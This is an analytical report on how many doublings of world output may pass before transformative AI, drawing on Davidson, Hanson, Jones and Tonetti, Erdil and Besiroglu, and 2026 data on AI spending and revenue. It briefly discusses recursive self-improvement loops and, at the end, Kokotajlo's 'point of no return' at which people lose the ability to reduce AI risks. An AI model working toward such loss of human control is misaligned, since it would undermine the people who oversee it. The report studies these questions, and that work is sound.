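| 21%, the highest figure he found | 6.4 | 18% | 4.5 |
| 73%, recent AI infrastructure spending | 18.6 | 39% | 1.5 |

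Every row uses the same estimate of how hard AGI is to build. Only the growth of research relative to the economy changes, and this moves the median from 29 economic doublings to fewer than two. A forecast in economic doublings therefore also includes a forecast of how long AI research can grow faster than the rest of the economy.

The last row is based on the rough tripling of spending by the four largest companies between 2024 and 2026. That figure overstates the growth of research, because much of the equipment serves customers and the number of researchers has surely grown more slowly. Even so, spending on AI is growing far faster than the 11% in Davidson's central case.

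Growth of 73% a year cannot last for an economic doubling. The $720 billion is about 0.5% of GWP, and at that pace it would exceed all of GWP in about ten years. Five years of such growth is more conceivable. Spending would then reach about 7% of GWP, and if cumulative research grew as fast as spending, it would double four times. Davidson's inputs give a 12% chance of AGI in those five years, which are about a fifth of an economic doubling, whereas the exponential model of growth phases gives less than 2% (own calculations). Once AI research can grow only as fast as the economy, the first row applies again, with even lower chances because more trials would have failed.

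None of this takes into account how good AI has become. Davidson left that out deliberately and thought the omission made the near-term probabilities too high, since the AI of 2020 was far from AGI. In late 2026, it more likely makes them too low. The person isolated since 1956 would not know that AI already makes software engineers more productive, which Charles Jones (2026) treats as clearly established in *AI and Our Economic Future*.

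### Hanson's innovation budget

Davidson assumes that research will keep growing, but Hanson doubts that it can. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that if innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, it will slow to almost nothing once falling birth rates shrink the population and then the economy. He expects the population to peak in about thirty years. Innovation might not recover for centuries, until some time after fertility rises again.

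To find how much innovation remains, Hanson assumes that the economy grows steadily until the peak and then shrinks steadily forever. The total innovation during the decline is finite even though the decline never ends, so Hanson asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same amount.

Let output at the peak be 1. If it then halves every *H* years, total output from that point on is *H*/ln 2. An economy that instead keeps doubling every *D* years produces (*D*/ln 2) · (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in its next *T* years. Setting the two equal gives 2^(*T*/*D*) = 1 + *H*/*D*, so

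*T* = *D* · log₂(1 + *H*/*D*).

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, close to the average since 1980. The halving time depends on fertility. At 1.05 births per woman, each generation is half the size of the last, so population halves every thirty years. The table adds the thirty years before the peak to *T*. The last column divides that sum by 23.9 (own calculation).

| Births per woman | Halving time | Innovation left, in years of familiar growth | Innovation left, in doublings |
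|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73.3 | 3.1 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 91.9 | 3.8 |

The last row is a little too generous. If 1.05 births per woman halve each generation, 2.1 keep the population steady, and a fertility of 1.68 would halve it in about 93 years. The budget would then be 85 years, or 3.5 doublings (own calculation). Hanson considers all these figures slight overestimates because a real economy would slow before it began to shrink.

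These are doublings of accumulated innovation. GWP itself would double only about 1.3 times before the peak and then fall. If a transition requires the economy to reach a size twice as far away as the peak, it would never happen on this path. If it requires a certain amount of accumulated innovation, the limit is about three doublings. In the middle case, the world would produce over seven times as much after today as in all of history so far (own calculation).

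### Why Hanson expects AI to be late

The budget sets a deadline for AI because cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers and keep the economy growing. Hanson thinks building it in time will be "quite a challenge", and that deliberately slowing AI down would make this harder. People also have to turn a basic idea into a working technology, lower its cost by producing it at scale and get regulators to approve it before the decline goes too far.

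Hanson's pessimism comes partly from experience. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls that impressive demonstrations persuaded him in 1983 to leave graduate school in physics for AI research, where he spent nine years. He says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He thinks people misjudge how far away human-level AI is because their own minds feel simple to them. He put the median date for its arrival at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years.

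That interview is undated, but GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were then in the news. In November 2019, Bergal (2019) had talked with Hanson and reported that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century or perhaps several centuries away. In February 2026, Hanson wrote in *AI is Acceleration* that recent events had not taught people much more about the social impact of AI, but he gave no new date. At 3% growth, 2150 is 5.3 economic doublings from now (own calculation), well beyond the largest of his innovation budgets.

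Hanson also looks for a warning sign in how much the world pays for the work of humans, machines, computers and AI. When he gave the interview, AI's share was very low and had been rising very slowly. Capital spending on AI has been rising quickly, but it measures only what companies hope AI will earn. If the revenue follows, his indicator will point to a much earlier date than 2150.

### Whether a smaller population would stop AI research

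A reader of Hanson's essay objected that he had cause and effect partly backwards, because innovation made larger populations possible. The reader added that with better institutions, a world with a tenth of today's people might innovate more than ours does. The first point does not refute Hanson, since in Kremer's account of history population and innovation each increase the other. The second is more serious, though nobody has yet shown that institutions could make up for losing so many people. Hanson would point to the poor record of past attempts to promote innovation.

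Hanson's argument is weaker for AI than for innovation in general because AI gets a small share of the world's resources. Raising AI infrastructure spending from 0.5% to 10% of GWP would make up for more than four halvings of the economy. At Hanson's middle rate of decline, four halvings take 240 years (own calculations). AI research could therefore keep growing in a shrinking economy long after most other research had declined.

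If AI research kept its present share of the economy under Hanson's middle scenario, cumulative AI research would still double 4.8 times, compared with 3.1 times for innovation as a whole, because all past AI research amounts to only about ten years of work at the current rate. Davidson's formula then gives a 14% chance of AGI before innovation stops. If AI research instead grew by 11% a year until the peak and then shrank with the economy, the cumulative total would double 7.8 times and the chance would rise to 21% (own calculations). So even a reader who rejects Hanson's date of 2150 could accept that AGI will probably not arrive before innovation stops, provided that reader also accepts Davidson's first-trial probability and ignores the present state of AI.

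AI already does some of the work that Hanson's budget assigns to people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that "the bits contributed by the programmer are increasingly sparse". If this spreads from programming to the rest of research, the pace of innovation will depend less and less on the number of people. But Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so the tasks that still need people could hold back the rest for decades. Until AI can take over most of those tasks, a falling population would still slow research.

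## How AI would produce a transition, and where the count stops

Investment can multiply machines but not people, which is a large part of why growth stays steady. AI that did people's work would remove that limit, and most growth models then predict an acceleration. Whether the acceleration would amount to a transition depends on which tasks still need people and how much the rest of the economy depends on those tasks. A count of doublings that stops when such AI exists could therefore end several doublings before one that stops when growth has changed, which might never happen.

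### When growth accelerates

Economists often describe production with the formula

*Y* = *A* · *K*^*α* · *L*^(1−*α*).

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *α* is about a third, capital's usual share of income. If firms double their capital while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26% (own calculation). Each further doubling adds another 26% but takes twice as much investment as the last, so growth from investment alone fades.

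If AI systems can do everything workers do, labour becomes one more thing that firms can buy. Doubling both *K* and *L* doubles output, which pays for twice as much investment, so growth no longer fades. It doesn't accelerate either, as long as technology stays the same.

For growth to accelerate, technology has to respond to output as well. Let *β* be the combined exponent on all the inputs that investment can increase. It equals *α* if those inputs are only capital, and 1 if they include labour. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%. If output rises by 1% and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it, the inputs eventually rise by 1% and technology by *r*%. Together they raise output by

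(*β* + *r*)%.

If this is more than 1%, each round of the loop adds more than the one before, and growth accelerates. If it is less, growth slows unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, keeps it going.

Erdil later reviewed these arguments with Tamay Besiroglu. Their paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), takes *r* to be about 0.32, from a study of American productivity. *β* + *r* is then about 0.65 with capital alone, and 1.32 with AI that can do all work. With such AI, growth would accelerate if *β* were above 0.68, so returns to investment could diminish quite a lot without preventing acceleration.

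Measured in doublings, though, this acceleration is gradual. If doubling research spending doubles the rate of improvement at any given level of technology, each doubling of output eventually raises the growth rate by only 18%. Growth would then take about 14 doublings to rise tenfold, for example from 3% to 30% (own calculations). The loop alone therefore can't produce such a jump within a few doublings, so the jump has to come from how cheaply firms can add workers.

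### What an AI worker would have to cost

To isolate this effect, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and let firms spend part of their investment on AI workers. Growth settles above 30% a year if the cost *c* of one AI worker satisfies

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) · $150,000,

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. The review uses an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, enough computing power to match that cost about $15,000. Investing 20% of output would then be enough, which is a normal rate for Western countries.

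The predicted growth rate depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. At $150,000 instead of $15,000, the same investment would produce growth of about 6%, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment (own calculation). The $15,000 price is based on the assumptions that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI can do every kind of job, including physical ones. If these assumptions hold, the economy does not need to grow further before the transition starts. Delays of a few years in building the AI workforce lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

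Hanson had reached a similar result in 2001 with a model in which machines take over most jobs once they become cheap enough. Growth in that model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves.

### Two estimates and a sceptic

In the best-known assessment, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argues that AI systems could replace the missing people in Kremer's loop, because higher output would pay for more AI systems. He calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain" and gives it about a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

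Economists in the survey he consulted were far more doubtful. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The survey did not mention advanced AI, however, and its respondents did not consider themselves specialists in forecasting that far ahead.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". If growth stays at 3% until then, this implies a median of a little over three doublings (own calculation). They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, but think stopping the process would take lasting coordination among many countries while AI kept getting cheaper to train.

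In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and found 30% growth "very unlikely". Davidson had pointed out that growth had already risen tenfold once, from 0.3% to 3%. Jones replied that this ratio depends on a tiny and uncertain ancient growth rate, and would be infinite if that rate was really zero. The historical evidence is stronger for a rise of three percentage points, which is far less than reaching 30% would require.

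His larger objection is that when people get very good at something, it stops mattering much to the economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Corn is now cheap, and farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent. Computing has followed the same course. More self-driving cars likewise won't get anyone across town much faster, and AI scientists who needed a larger particle collider would have to wait for someone to build it.

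Davidson answered that the world could grow enormously without inventing new kinds of infrastructure. If everyone consumed what people with a million dollars a year consume today, average income would rise about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings (own calculation), which would take 18 years at 30% growth. Some of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations, can't be supplied to everyone. The example still shows that the first few doublings at 30% growth would not have to depend on entirely new products, though it doesn't show that AI could do all the work involved.

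### How a few tasks hold output back

Suppose that making a product takes ten tasks, each of which takes one hour. If AI makes nine of them ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 hours to 1.9, and output rises 5.3-fold. If AI makes the nine tasks a thousand times as fast, output rises 9.9-fold. Even if they take no time, output can rise only tenfold, because the last task still takes an hour. Increasing the speedup on the nine tasks from tenfold to unlimited therefore adds less than one doubling of output (own calculations).

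The general version uses the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. If AI does a share *s* of the economy's work with unlimited productivity and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

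(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

The table converts this into doublings (own calculations).

| Share of the economy automated | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, all software | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 33%, all cognitive work | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 99% | 2.8 | 6.6 | 20 |

The first two shares are examples from the paper, which uses a *σ* of 0.3. At that value, unlimited productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Computers provide some of the evidence for a low *σ*. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0%, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace other things. But estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper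 limits on *σ*, and choosing 0.5 instead of 0.3 would more than double every entry in the first column.

The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle, whereas the tenfold limit in the ten-task example assumes that they all move to the one remaining task. For cognitive work, with a *σ* of 0.3, the gain would rise from 19% to 48% if all the displaced workers moved to other jobs and were as productive there as the existing workers (own calculations). That is still only 0.6 of a doubling. AI that does everything a remote worker can do might therefore transform many jobs without causing a transition.

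### An explosion that takes decades

The same weak links explain why automation matters so much over time. According to Jones and Tonetti, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Growth came mainly from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023.

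To project future growth, the paper adds a feedback loop in which automation and research speed each other up. In its first scenario, machines keep improving at the historical rate for private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

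Even in the fast scenario, total output doubles about twice between 2020 and 2040, before growth reaches 10% (own calculation). The scenario also implies growth of about 5% in 2026, and no large rich economy is now growing that fast. Its dates would therefore have to move later, even if AI eventually put the economy on that path.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) takes the opposite view. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. In the version of the scenarios it discusses, the fastest reached 13% by that year.

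Both scenarios depend on what share of the tasks still done by people is automated each year, and this rate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti estimated it at 1.7% for private business by having ChatGPT list the important tasks in each industry and judge when firms had automated them. In their approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if the rate is above about 1.75%. If the true rate is half their estimate, growth settles at around 1.3% a year (own calculations). The historical record is therefore consistent with either outcome, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change.

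### Faster AI research without faster growth

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. This loop could accelerate while the rest of the economy carried on as before, because it needs only skills that help with AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these narrow skills from the broad ones that raise output. AI could get better at mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check the results, without getting better at the many jobs where they can't.

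By one rough estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For that, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Since the first coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%, though that figure has recently been rising.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the loop needs AI both to become able to do more research tasks and to do more work with the same computing power. Each kind of progress must score above 1 on a measure of progress relative to research effort. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and the loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations.

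Higher output can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips and data. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek works out when a network of such loops accelerates. Applied to AI, as Cunningham and colleagues show, the condition is that the strengths of three channels add up to more than 1:

- AI improves its own algorithms.
- AI raises output, which pays for more training computation and data.
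- AI raises output, which pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

Strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would be enough together, although none would be enough alone (own example). *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes Davidson's conditions for explosive growth as demanding. However, the output in the second and third channels need not be GWP. An AI company's revenue can also pay for chips, so the economy could strengthen the loop without world growth changing much.

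Many of these models end in infinite output or infinite ability, but growth can speed up forever without either becoming infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI abilities can reach infinity in finite time only if the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. He gives an example in which each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. In the earlier hyperbolic example for output, with an exponent of 0.55, the first doubling raised growth from 3% to 4.4%, and growth reached 30% after six. If every doubling instead added the same 1.4 percentage points, the first doubling would look identical, but reaching 30% would take about 19 doublings (own calculation).

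### Four doublings on the way to very fast growth

Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. On one hypothetical path, successive doublings take eight, four, two and one years (own calculations).

| Doubling | Average annual growth | Years since the path began, at its end | Doublings completed |
|---|---|---|---|
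| 8-year | 9% | 8 | 1 |
| 4-year | 19% | 12 | 2 |
| 2-year | 41% | 14 | 3 |
| 1-year | 100% | 15 | 4 |

This is a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. A count that ends at the first signs of faster growth stops at the start of the eight-year doubling. Counting from there until growth becomes explosive, at 30% a year, adds roughly two doublings, counting until the one-year doubling begins adds three, and counting until it finishes adds four.

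All four could agree about when AI will arrive, what it will do and how fast the economy will grow, and still give different counts. A forecaster who expects the first signs in 0.05 doublings would answer 3.05, about sixty times as many, if the count continued until the one-year doubling begins. One who expects them in eleven doublings would answer 14. In both cases, the later stopping point adds three doublings over 14 years, as much growth as seventy years at 3% (own calculations).

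If takeoff were so fast that output grew at 3% a year until the year in which it doubled, the first signs and the one-year doubling would begin together, and the choice between them would not affect the count. The three extra doublings therefore depend on how gradual the transition will be, which can't be determined from past growth phases.

Some growth paths never reach the later endpoints. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's private-business scenario, growth in income per person approaches 19% a year in the very long run. Output would then double about every four years, so a count that ends with the first four-year doubling would eventually stop, but one that ends with the first one-year doubling never would.

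### The delay before AI spreads

Before any of these doublings begins, firms have to put capable AI to work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) expects AI systems doing research to bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If output kept pace, so that a century of 3% annual growth happened within ten years, the economy would grow 34% a year (own calculation). But the paper expects progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer simulation speeding up most, and drug trials, physical experiments and institutions with fixed schedules lagging behind.

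Adopting new equipment also takes time. Benjamin Jones points out that moving from horses to aircraft required airports, supply chains and new skills. He adds that owners and workers who stand to lose from such changes often try to block them. Davidson thinks AI could avoid much of this delay by giving expert advice to existing workers, with qualified people approving the results where the law requires it.

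Firms that reorganise around a new technology may also appear less productive at first. They spend money on training and new procedures, which official statistics mostly don't count as investment, and the measured gains come later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes this pattern as a productivity J-curve. Growth statistics could therefore miss the beginning of a transition even after businesses have started to use AI widely.

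Each year of delay adds to the count at the rate the economy is growing at the time (own calculations).

| Delay | Doublings added at 3% growth | At 6% growth | At 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 5 years | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 10 years | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 0.85 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

At ordinary growth rates, even a twenty-year delay adds less than one doubling. A long delay matters more if AI has already raised growth, but not enough to meet the chosen definition of transformative AI. Ten years of 6% growth would add almost one doubling, and a forecaster would have to decide whether to count those years as before the transition or as part of it.

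### Capable AI without a transition

If people must always do some essential tasks, the delay never ends. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some tasks may need people for at least several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. In the version of their model where machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth rises and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at the remaining tasks.

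Such an economy could still boom. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that automating most work within a short period could by itself produce a surge in output, though possibly a temporary one. With a *σ* of 0.3, automating 95% of the economy adds 1.9 doublings. If firms managed this in six years while ordinary growth continued, output would double about every three years until the gains ran out (own calculation). A count that stops at the first four-year doubling would therefore stop during this boom. But the boom would not be a transition to a new growth phase, because no new steady growth rate would follow.

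Because a transition may never happen, a forecaster should also report the chance of no transition separately. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that AI able to do most work will arrive within the next doubling, but only a 40% chance that such AI would ever cause a transition, and expects nothing else to cause one. Their median count to capable AI is less than one doubling, but their median count to a transition is infinite, because they think a transition will probably never happen. They can still give the chance of a transition within one, two or five doublings.

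## What economic statistics can show in advance

World output is growing at its usual pace in late 2026, but one leading AI company's revenue was doubling every few months in the spring. Neither fact is enough to determine how many doublings remain. Ordinary growth is only weak evidence against a transition, because there was little warning before earlier transitions. Depending on how soon AI revenue growth slows, AI could reach a tenth of the world economy after little more than a tenth of a doubling in world output, or never reach it.

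### How much warning past transitions gave

Erdil claims in the Metaculus essay that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time ahead, which today would be about ten years. He concludes that the lack of any sign of a transition now should not change anyone's estimate for the next century.

His figures for the length of each transition suggest even less warning. The change from foraging to farming took about 1,000 years, when output had been doubling about every 100,000 years. The change from farming to industry took about 200 years, when output had been doubling about every 1,000 years. If nobody could foresee a change before it began, people had between 1% and 20% of the earlier doubling time before it was complete. With a doubling time of 23 years, that is between three months and five years (own calculation).

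The British figures that Christiano cited against Erdil allow for a longer warning, since Britain's growth was already unusually fast about 300 years before it reached 2% a year. Those 300 years are roughly a third of a doubling at the farming pace, and a third of a doubling at today's pace takes about seven years (own calculation). But nobody in the fifteenth century could have known where this growth would lead. Erdil notes that industry in 1400 was not growing especially fast compared with anything else.

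Kokotajlo searched the long-run record for times when output doubled without first doubling over a much longer period. The start of farming, around 9000 BC, was probably one, though the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. However, it had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery, which can look like the start of a transition.

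Suppose every transition gives exactly half a doubling of warning. Ordinary growth today then rules out a transition within the next half-doubling. In the exponential model with ten elapsed doublings, this lowers the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 10%, and within a century from 26% to 23% (own calculations). Erdil is therefore roughly right about the next century. Ordinary growth is stronger evidence about the next decade, but only if the warning is that long, since with three months of warning it would rule out almost nothing.

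### Growth and AI spending in late 2026

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, forecasts no break from normal growth. It forecasts US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so its forecasts aren't evidence that it will.

AI is already affecting growth through investment. In January, according to Business Report's *Why the IMF is upgrading its global economic forecast for 2026* (2026), the IMF described American technology investment as growing at its strongest pace since 2001. The four largest AI spenders plan to spend $720 billion this year, which implies an average increase of $240 billion a year since 2024. That increase is about 0.2% of a world economy worth $111 trillion at market exchange rates, so it accounts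 for about 0.2 percentage points of world growth, or less if part of it reflects higher chip prices (own calculation). World growth fell by twice that much between 2025 and 2026, so nobody could identify AI's contribution from total growth alone.

American GDP is a poor guide to the size of the AI boom. Business Standard reports that imports offset some of the boost that AI gives to American growth, because GDP excludes what other countries produce. A chip made in Taiwan for an American data centre counts towards Taiwan's output. Gross world product (GWP) includes both countries' output, so it captures spending that American GDP leaves out.

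Growth has also become more concentrated. According to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), 32 economies now account for 95% of it, down from 54 six months earlier. A transition might well concentrate growth by starting in a few countries, as the industrial one did. But the energy shock from the war in the Middle East has hit oil and gas importers hard, which could concentrate growth without any transition.

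Investment reflects what companies expect from AI. A transition requires AI to raise what the economy can produce, which should appear as higher productivity, or output per hour of work. American output is growing 2.3% a year, and productivity can't be growing faster than that unless total hours worked are falling, so there is little room for a productivity boom. The IMF says it "remains to be seen" whether AI demand will lead to faster productivity growth.

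Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay for AI now. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reached $100 million in annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. It announced $30 billion in spring 2026. That 300-fold rise in about three years means revenue doubled every 4.4 months on average (own calculation). By early May it was reportedly close to $45 billion, or 0.04% of gross world product.

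### Extrapolating AI's share of the economy

Erdil thinks the part of the economy that will cause a transition should be growing fast and have a plausible way to keep growing until it dominates the economy. One can turn this into an estimate by projecting when AI's share of gross world product will become large.

Suppose AI revenue is a share *s* of GWP and doubles every *d* years, while GWP doubles every *D* years. Each year, AI revenue completes 1/*d* doublings and GWP completes 1/*D*, so the share completes the difference. To reach a larger share *s\**, it has to double log₂(*s\**/*s*) times, which takes

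*t* = log₂(*s\**/*s*) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*)

years. Dividing *t* by *D* gives the number of economic doublings.

Suppose AI revenue starts at 0.1% of gross world product (GWP) and doubles every year, while GWP doubles every 23 years. For AI revenue to reach 10% of GWP, its share must rise a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. This takes about seven years, in which GWP goes through 0.3 doublings.

The formula assumes that GWP growth stays at its normal rate, as it would if customers paid for AI by spending less on other things. If AI revenue instead comes on top of 3% growth in everything else, GWP completes about 0.45 doublings in those seven years (own calculation).

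In that second case, growth statistics would still look normal for the first half of the period. A sector that doubles in a year adds roughly its own share of the economy to that year's growth, so it would add 0.1 percentage points at the start and one point about three and a half years later, when its share reaches 1%. A clear warning would come only in the last three and a half years, or about 0.15 doublings at the normal rate (own calculations).

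The next table applies the formula to current data and shows what happens if growth slows, as it usually does when companies get bigger. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that fast-growing software companies' growth rates fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The last two rows therefore assume that each doubling takes 1.5 times or twice as long as the one before. All results are this report's own calculations.

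| Series | Share of GWP now | Doubling time at the start | Time to reach 10% | Economic doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1% | 1 year | 6.9 years | 0.30 |
| Investment by the four largest AI spenders | 0.65% | 1.3 years | 5.3 years | 0.23 |
| Anthropic's revenue, steady growth | 0.04% | 4.4 months | 2.9 years | 0.13 |
| Anthropic's revenue, each doubling 1.5 times as long | 0.04% | 4.4 months | 31 years | 1.3 |
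| Anthropic's revenue, each doubling twice as long | 0.04% | 4.4 months | never | – |

In the last row, Anthropic's share peaks below 1.5% after about thirty years, when its revenue starts growing more slowly than the world economy. The last three rows start from the same revenue and growth rate, so their results differ only because of their assumptions about slowing growth.

Anthropic is only one company, and including its competitors would raise the starting share. Starting from twice the share shortens the time by only about four months if growth is steady, but cuts it from 31 years to 15 under the milder slowdown (own calculations).

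So far, Anthropic's growth has not followed the usual pattern. Its revenue tripled in a single quarter of 2026, faster than its earlier average. But journalists obtained a company projection of about $150 billion in revenue for 2029. That would be a little over 0.1% of GWP (own calculation), so either Anthropic was being very cautious or it expected growth to slow drastically.

The formula doesn't distinguish a transition from an ordinary success. Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain, increased its sales from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that pace, its sales would reach 10% of GWP in 66 years, or 2.9 doublings of GWP (own calculation). Nobody expects this, because demand for sandwiches is limited. Erdil therefore asks for a plausible way for the growth to continue. AI has one, since it could in principle do most of the work that people are now paid for. Whether it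 will do so depends on what it can learn, which a revenue curve can't show.

An AI sector that reached 10% of gross world product would not by itself be a transition, because its share could level off there, as the shares of many large industries have. But if the sector were still doubling every year at that point, it would add about ten percentage points to annual world growth or displace other spending on a very large scale.

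### Extrapolating the share of work automated

Hanson gets a far longer estimate by extrapolating from how much work machines have taken over so far. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, Erdil says Hanson likes this kind of extrapolation. AI has automated only a tiny part of the economy, so continuing the trend suggests that the rest will take centuries.

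In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says he also asks AI researchers how far their own specialty has come in the past twenty years. He trusts their answers more than their guesses about when human-level AI will arrive, because people who have worked on a problem for decades know which obstacles remain. The guesses are also inconsistent. In one survey, researchers gave dates about twice as far away for most people losing their jobs as for computers being able to do almost everything. If a specialty had covered a tenth of the distance in twenty years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace, or 7.8 doublings (own example).

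In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, Hanson (2019) used O\*NET, an American database of about 800 occupations. Over twenty years, raters scored how automated each occupation was on a scale from one to five. Twenty-five mostly mundane job features predicted half the variation in the scores, and these relationships hardly changed over the period. Increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on its pay or number of workers. The one clear trend Hanson found was that jobs themselves were changing in ways that made them easier to automate.

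Hanson takes this as a sign that automation is steady. In *This Time Isn't Different*, an essay quoted in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All*, he argues that each boom in automation brings predictions of mass unemployment, while machines go on displacing workers at a "pretty slow & steady rate". As a rough illustration, if machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business, automating 90% of them would take 134 years, or 5.8 doublings (own calculation).

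The two methods disagree so much largely because Hanson's method projects growth by addition, while the share method projects it by multiplication. Suppose AI's share of the economy rises from 0.1% to 0.2% in a year. If it keeps doubling every year, it reaches 10% about six years later. If it keeps gaining 0.1 percentage points a year, it needs another 98 years, or 4.3 economic doublings (own calculations). New technologies often spread by multiplication at first and slow down later. Hanson's method is therefore likely to underestimate how fast a technology spreads when it is new, and the share method is likely to overestimate the speed once the easiest customers have bought it.

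Hanson's automation data and AI revenue also measure different things. Most of the automation in Hanson's data has nothing to do with AI, as he points out, so a rapid change in the small part that involves AI would barely affect the total. AI revenue can understate how much work AI does. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, revenue equal to 1% of all wages could represent 10% of the work (own example).

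The automated share also depends on how it is defined. By one measure in *Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019), rich countries already have the equivalent of 49 robots for every person, so machines do 98% of the work, yet about as many people work as before. But automation has barely begun if it is measured by the share of today's paid jobs that AI can do from start to finish. A trend in the automated share means little unless the forecaster says which tasks are in the total.

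Erdil does not accept the extrapolation to centuries either. He prefers to count the core abilities that AI has gained and those it still lacks. Measures of ability have been changing much faster than measures of automation. The evaluation group METR tracks how long a software task, measured by the time a human needs for it, AI can complete with a 50% success rate. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) reports that this length has been doubling about every seven months, and perhaps faster since 2024. At a seven-month pace, it would double nearly forty times while the economy doubled once (own calculation). But the measure covers only software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs.

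Jobs can take decades to automate after the technology to do so exists. Inventors had an automatic telephone exchange by 1892, but the number of human operators did not peak until 1920, and the last manual switching jobs disappeared around 1980. At 3% growth, the 28 years to the peak would be 1.2 economic doublings (own calculation). Someone tracking employment would have seen no sign of automation during those years.

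Hanson expects more warning than this suggests. He argues that innovation mostly comes from many small improvements, so AI is unlikely to jump from doing little work to doing nearly all of it. If progress is steady, job ratings should start to depart from their old trend well before a transition, so he recommends tracking them. His ratings covered the two decades before 2019, when language models were barely used in the economy. They are a useful baseline but can't show whether the trend has changed since.

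### Decisive events before growth changes

In a 2020 essay on GDP, Kokotajlo gives a reason not to wait for signs in economic statistics. He is most concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI may need quite different abilities to bring that about than to speed up growth, and each effect has its own delay. He argues that anyone who expects the two to happen together has to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar.

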